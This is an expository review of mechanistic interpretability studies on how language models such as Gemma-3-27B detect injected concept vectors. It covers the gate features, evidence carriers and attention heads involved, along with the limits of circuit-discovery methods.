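Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out all three kinds of experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B and injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4. They ran 100 trials for each of 500 words, including the 50 from Lindsey's experiment. Another model judged whether each answer claimed to detect a thought, and separately whether it named the injected concept.

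Gemma reported a thought on 38% of trials on average, but it detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, including "garlic", which it always detected, and never detected 63 others, including "silk" and "irony". Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from differences between concepts, as it did in the experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues with this model.

Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They chose the 32% threshold because it made the two groups easiest to distinguish using the concepts' vectors, so it doesn't mark a natural boundary.

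Each question began with a trial number from 1 to 10, and with these prompts the model never reported a thought when nothing had been injected. Some other trial numbers produced false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

Before looking for components, Macar and colleagues tested whether detection depends only on how far a vector points in a single direction that favours "yes". If it did, the difference between two concept vectors and the reverse of that difference could not both produce a report. Both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, and in 3.2% of pairs of seldom-detected concepts. At least part of the mechanism must therefore respond to changes in opposite directions, which would also explain why Lindsey's reversed vectors produced reports.

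### Features that hold the answer at "no"

To locate the mechanism, Macar and colleagues ablated one MLP at a time in the layers after the injection, replacing its output with its average output from runs without an injection. Ablating the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component that significantly increased detection when they patched its output from an injected run into an uninjected one. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect.

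Layer 45 thus partly passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency. More than 60% of the detections remained after its ablation, so other layers must also contribute.

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to look inside the MLPs. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP using many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the output, and researchers label it by looking at the text that activates it most.

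They ranked the features by how strongly each one directly favoured "no" over "yes" at the last token of the prompt, and took the top 200 as candidate gates. Many of these are active in or just before negative answers. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. Reversing the vector also lowers the gate's activity, so plotting activity against injection strength gives an upside-down V. The gates seem to keep the model answering "no" until an injection suppresses them.

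Macar and colleagues tested this by undoing the suppression. Their procedure, which they call ablation, resets each gate to its value without an injection instead of switching it off. This usually turns the gate back up. As they reset more gates, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they did the reverse, giving the gates in uninjected runs the values they have after an injection, detection rose to at most 25.1%.

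Part of the first result was predictable. The researchers had selected the gates for favouring "no", so turning them up should produce more denials. The experiment still shows that the injection had turned the gates down and that most detections depended on this. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly favoured "yes" made no meaningful difference, so a large direct effect on the answer is not enough to make a feature important here.

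It is tempting to read these percentages as the gates' share of the effect. Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections, though, and the gates alone produced almost two thirds as many as the full injection, which adds up to more than the whole. A hypothetical example shows why such figures need not add up. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" through the gates and 2 through other routes:

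| Through the gates | Through other routes | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 1% |
| +3 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 0 | +2 | −3 | 5% |
| +3 | +2 | 0 | 50% |

Resetting the gates would cut detection from 50% to 5%, so they look almost indispensable. But patching only the gates would raise detection from 1% to 12%, which suggests a fairly weak effect. Measured in log-odds, each effect is about three fifths of the full change between 1% and 50%.

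### From the injection to the gates

The gates are mostly in layers 45 to 61, so something has to connect them to the injection at layer 37. Macar and colleagues looked for earlier features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output suppresses the gates. They call these evidence carriers. Some respond to particular concepts. For example, a feature for geological terms becomes active when the concept is "granite". Others respond to more general things, such as interjections. Evidence carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection.

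For six concepts, Macar and colleagues ablated all the carriers they had found for the top gate. The gate's activity roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Ablating features with only a weak influence on the gate changed little. The team had picked the carriers because these features suppress the gate, so an increase was expected, but its size suggests that the carriers account for much of the suppression.

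In the proposed circuit, then, the injection activates the carriers, the carriers suppress the gates, and the model can then say "yes". The evidence is strongest for the gates' effect on the answer and weakest for the carriers' effect on it. Ablating the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, and patching them into uninjected runs had a similarly small effect.

### Why the model misses some concepts

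If this circuit is right, the model misses a concept when the injection doesn't suppress the gates enough. The top gate does stay more active for concepts the model rarely detects. The model never reports "Monuments", for example, even though that concept activates carriers that suppress the gate.

This difference could help explain the failures, but it is small. Across concepts, the correlation between the top gate's activity and detection was −0.228, so this gate accounts for only about 5% of the variation. A prediction from 4,500 features in the later layers accounted for 62%, compared with 44% for a prediction from the concept vector alone. The features after the injection therefore contain much information about success, but it is spread over many of them. A more direct test would suppress the gates further on trials with a rarely detected concept and check whether the model starts to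 report it.

Two other experiments suggest that many failures occur because the model doesn't report what it detects. In one, Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. At a strength of 2, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the rate of false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts.

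In the other, they trained a bias vector, which the model adds to one MLP's output on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts so that the model would name the concept if there was an injection and deny detecting one otherwise. On 100 new concepts, the best vector raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting the injection and naming the concept correctly by about 55, with no false reports. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it can't carry information about whether there was an injection or which concept was injected. That information must already have been in the activations.

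Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mostly amplifies the existing circuit, but the vector also changes it. With the vector in place, the top gate is already suppressed and later features account for more of the effect. The model made no false reports, so if the vector suppresses this gate on uninjected trials too, something else must be keeping its answer "no".

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

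Hundreds of thousands of features meet the criteria for evidence carriers, and no small group of them is necessary or sufficient. The network may work by adding up many weak signals. But this part of the account is hard to test, because with so many features, nearly any injection will activate some of them.

The circuit also doesn't explain how the model names the concept. To study naming separately, Macar and colleagues started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought. The model then named the right concept on 57.7% of trials, and resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2%. Naming also worked better with injections in later layers, whereas detection worked best with injections in the middle layers. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate.

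It is also unclear what the circuit does in ordinary use. The version of Gemma without chat training reported thoughts in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection, and its top gate showed the upside-down V only weakly. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, has published versions from each stage of its training. The earliest version to distinguish injections from control trials came after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Macar and colleagues repeated this kind of training, detection exceeded false reports by 14.4 points, compared with only 0.6 when they randomly swapped the better and worse answers.

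Presumably nobody designed this training to teach models about injected vectors, so the gates probably developed for another purpose. They may make the model answer "no" to doubtful questions. Researchers could check whether injections suppress the same gates during unrelated questions, and whether odd but natural text also suppresses them. If natural text never does, the circuit would support claim 4 for injections without supporting claim 3.

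### Attention heads in three smaller models

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues identify a different set of components. They criticise Macar and colleagues for relying on a model to judge the answers and on transcoders, which only approximate the original MLPs. The criticism of transcoders is fair when it comes to which features are involved. But Macar and colleagues made their changes in the original network, so the effects on its answers are real even if the features divide up the MLP's work imperfectly.

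Zou and colleagues gave each model ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and the researchers read its choice from the logits. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, Qwen3-4B found the right token on 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B on 44% and Gemma 3 12B on 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. These rates are for the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama also named a token on 37% of trials without an injection.

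Random vectors of the same length left accuracy below 10%, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the results.

They found two groups of attention heads. Changing the outputs of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model named any token. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which token it named. To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues took an uninjected run and patched in gate-head outputs from an injection at one token and router-head outputs from an injection at another. The table shows how often the model named each token:

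| Model | Token from the router heads' run | Token from the gate heads' run | Each of the other eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

When Qwen named a token, its answer followed the router heads about three quarters of the time, compared with only about half the time for Llama. This is better evidence about the heads' roles than ablation alone, because the experimenters could predict a particular answer and not just a worse one. Resetting the gate heads suppressed reports even when the router heads kept their outputs from an injected run.

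The experiments on the gate heads don't show that any one group of heads is both necessary and sufficient. Zou and colleagues trained a program to choose the 32 heads that best switched reports on, and separately the 32 that best switched them off. Both groups worked on new trials, but they might contain different heads.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the two studies' apparent disagreement about attention. Macar and colleagues found that no single head or attention layer was critical, but in their experiment the vector was apparently also present at the last token, where the MLPs could respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues injected the concept at one earlier token, and only attention can carry information from there to the end of the prompt. They didn't study the MLPs, so the models could use both attention and MLPs. Both papers describe "gates", but there is no evidence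 yet that these belong to the same circuit.

Zou and colleagues also investigated why models locate some concepts better than others. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector. For the better-located concepts, the main change in the keys was only 8% to 22% larger, but its projection onto the query was 20% to 80% larger. A miss may therefore occur because the change aligns poorly with the query, even though it is large enough. This evidence is correlational, and they suggest testing the explanation by altering the match between keys and queries.

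### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR (1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, each circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps.

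They also started from possible algorithms and searched for them in the network. There is more than one way to compute XOR:

- Check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms with different intermediate steps. Interventions on those steps did not rule out either algorithm, because both matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

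Some of this variety may be harmless. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and a network with two copies of a computation does contain two circuits. Conflicting algorithms are a more serious problem because they give different accounts of how the same network reaches its answer. Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, including accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network, adopting stricter criteria, and requiring several independent kinds of evidence. The first is reasonable for someone who only wants to improve detection, but it means giving up on finding out which algorithm the network uses.

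To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that, with sufficiently complex maps, networks matched the algorithm nearly perfectly even when they could not do the task.

A flexible map can perform a computation that researchers then attribute to the network. For example, if a layer only stores the two inputs of XOR as separate numbers, a map that can compute XOR will produce the answer from that layer, even though the network hasn't computed it yet. Restricting the maps helps. With linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained network. But that restriction assumes that networks represent the relevant variables linearly, and a good match can't establish this by itself.

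The problem with flexible maps is less serious for the circuit in Gemma-3-27B, because each transcoder feature adds a fixed direction and nobody adjusted the features to fit a theory of detection. Rival circuits are still possible, since another transcoder might divide the same MLP output into different features, and a different selection of those might change detection just as much. Training several transcoders and repeating the analysis would show whether the same gates reappear. The finding about layer 45 doesn't depend on the choice of transcoder, because Macar and colleagues established it by replacing the MLP's whole output.
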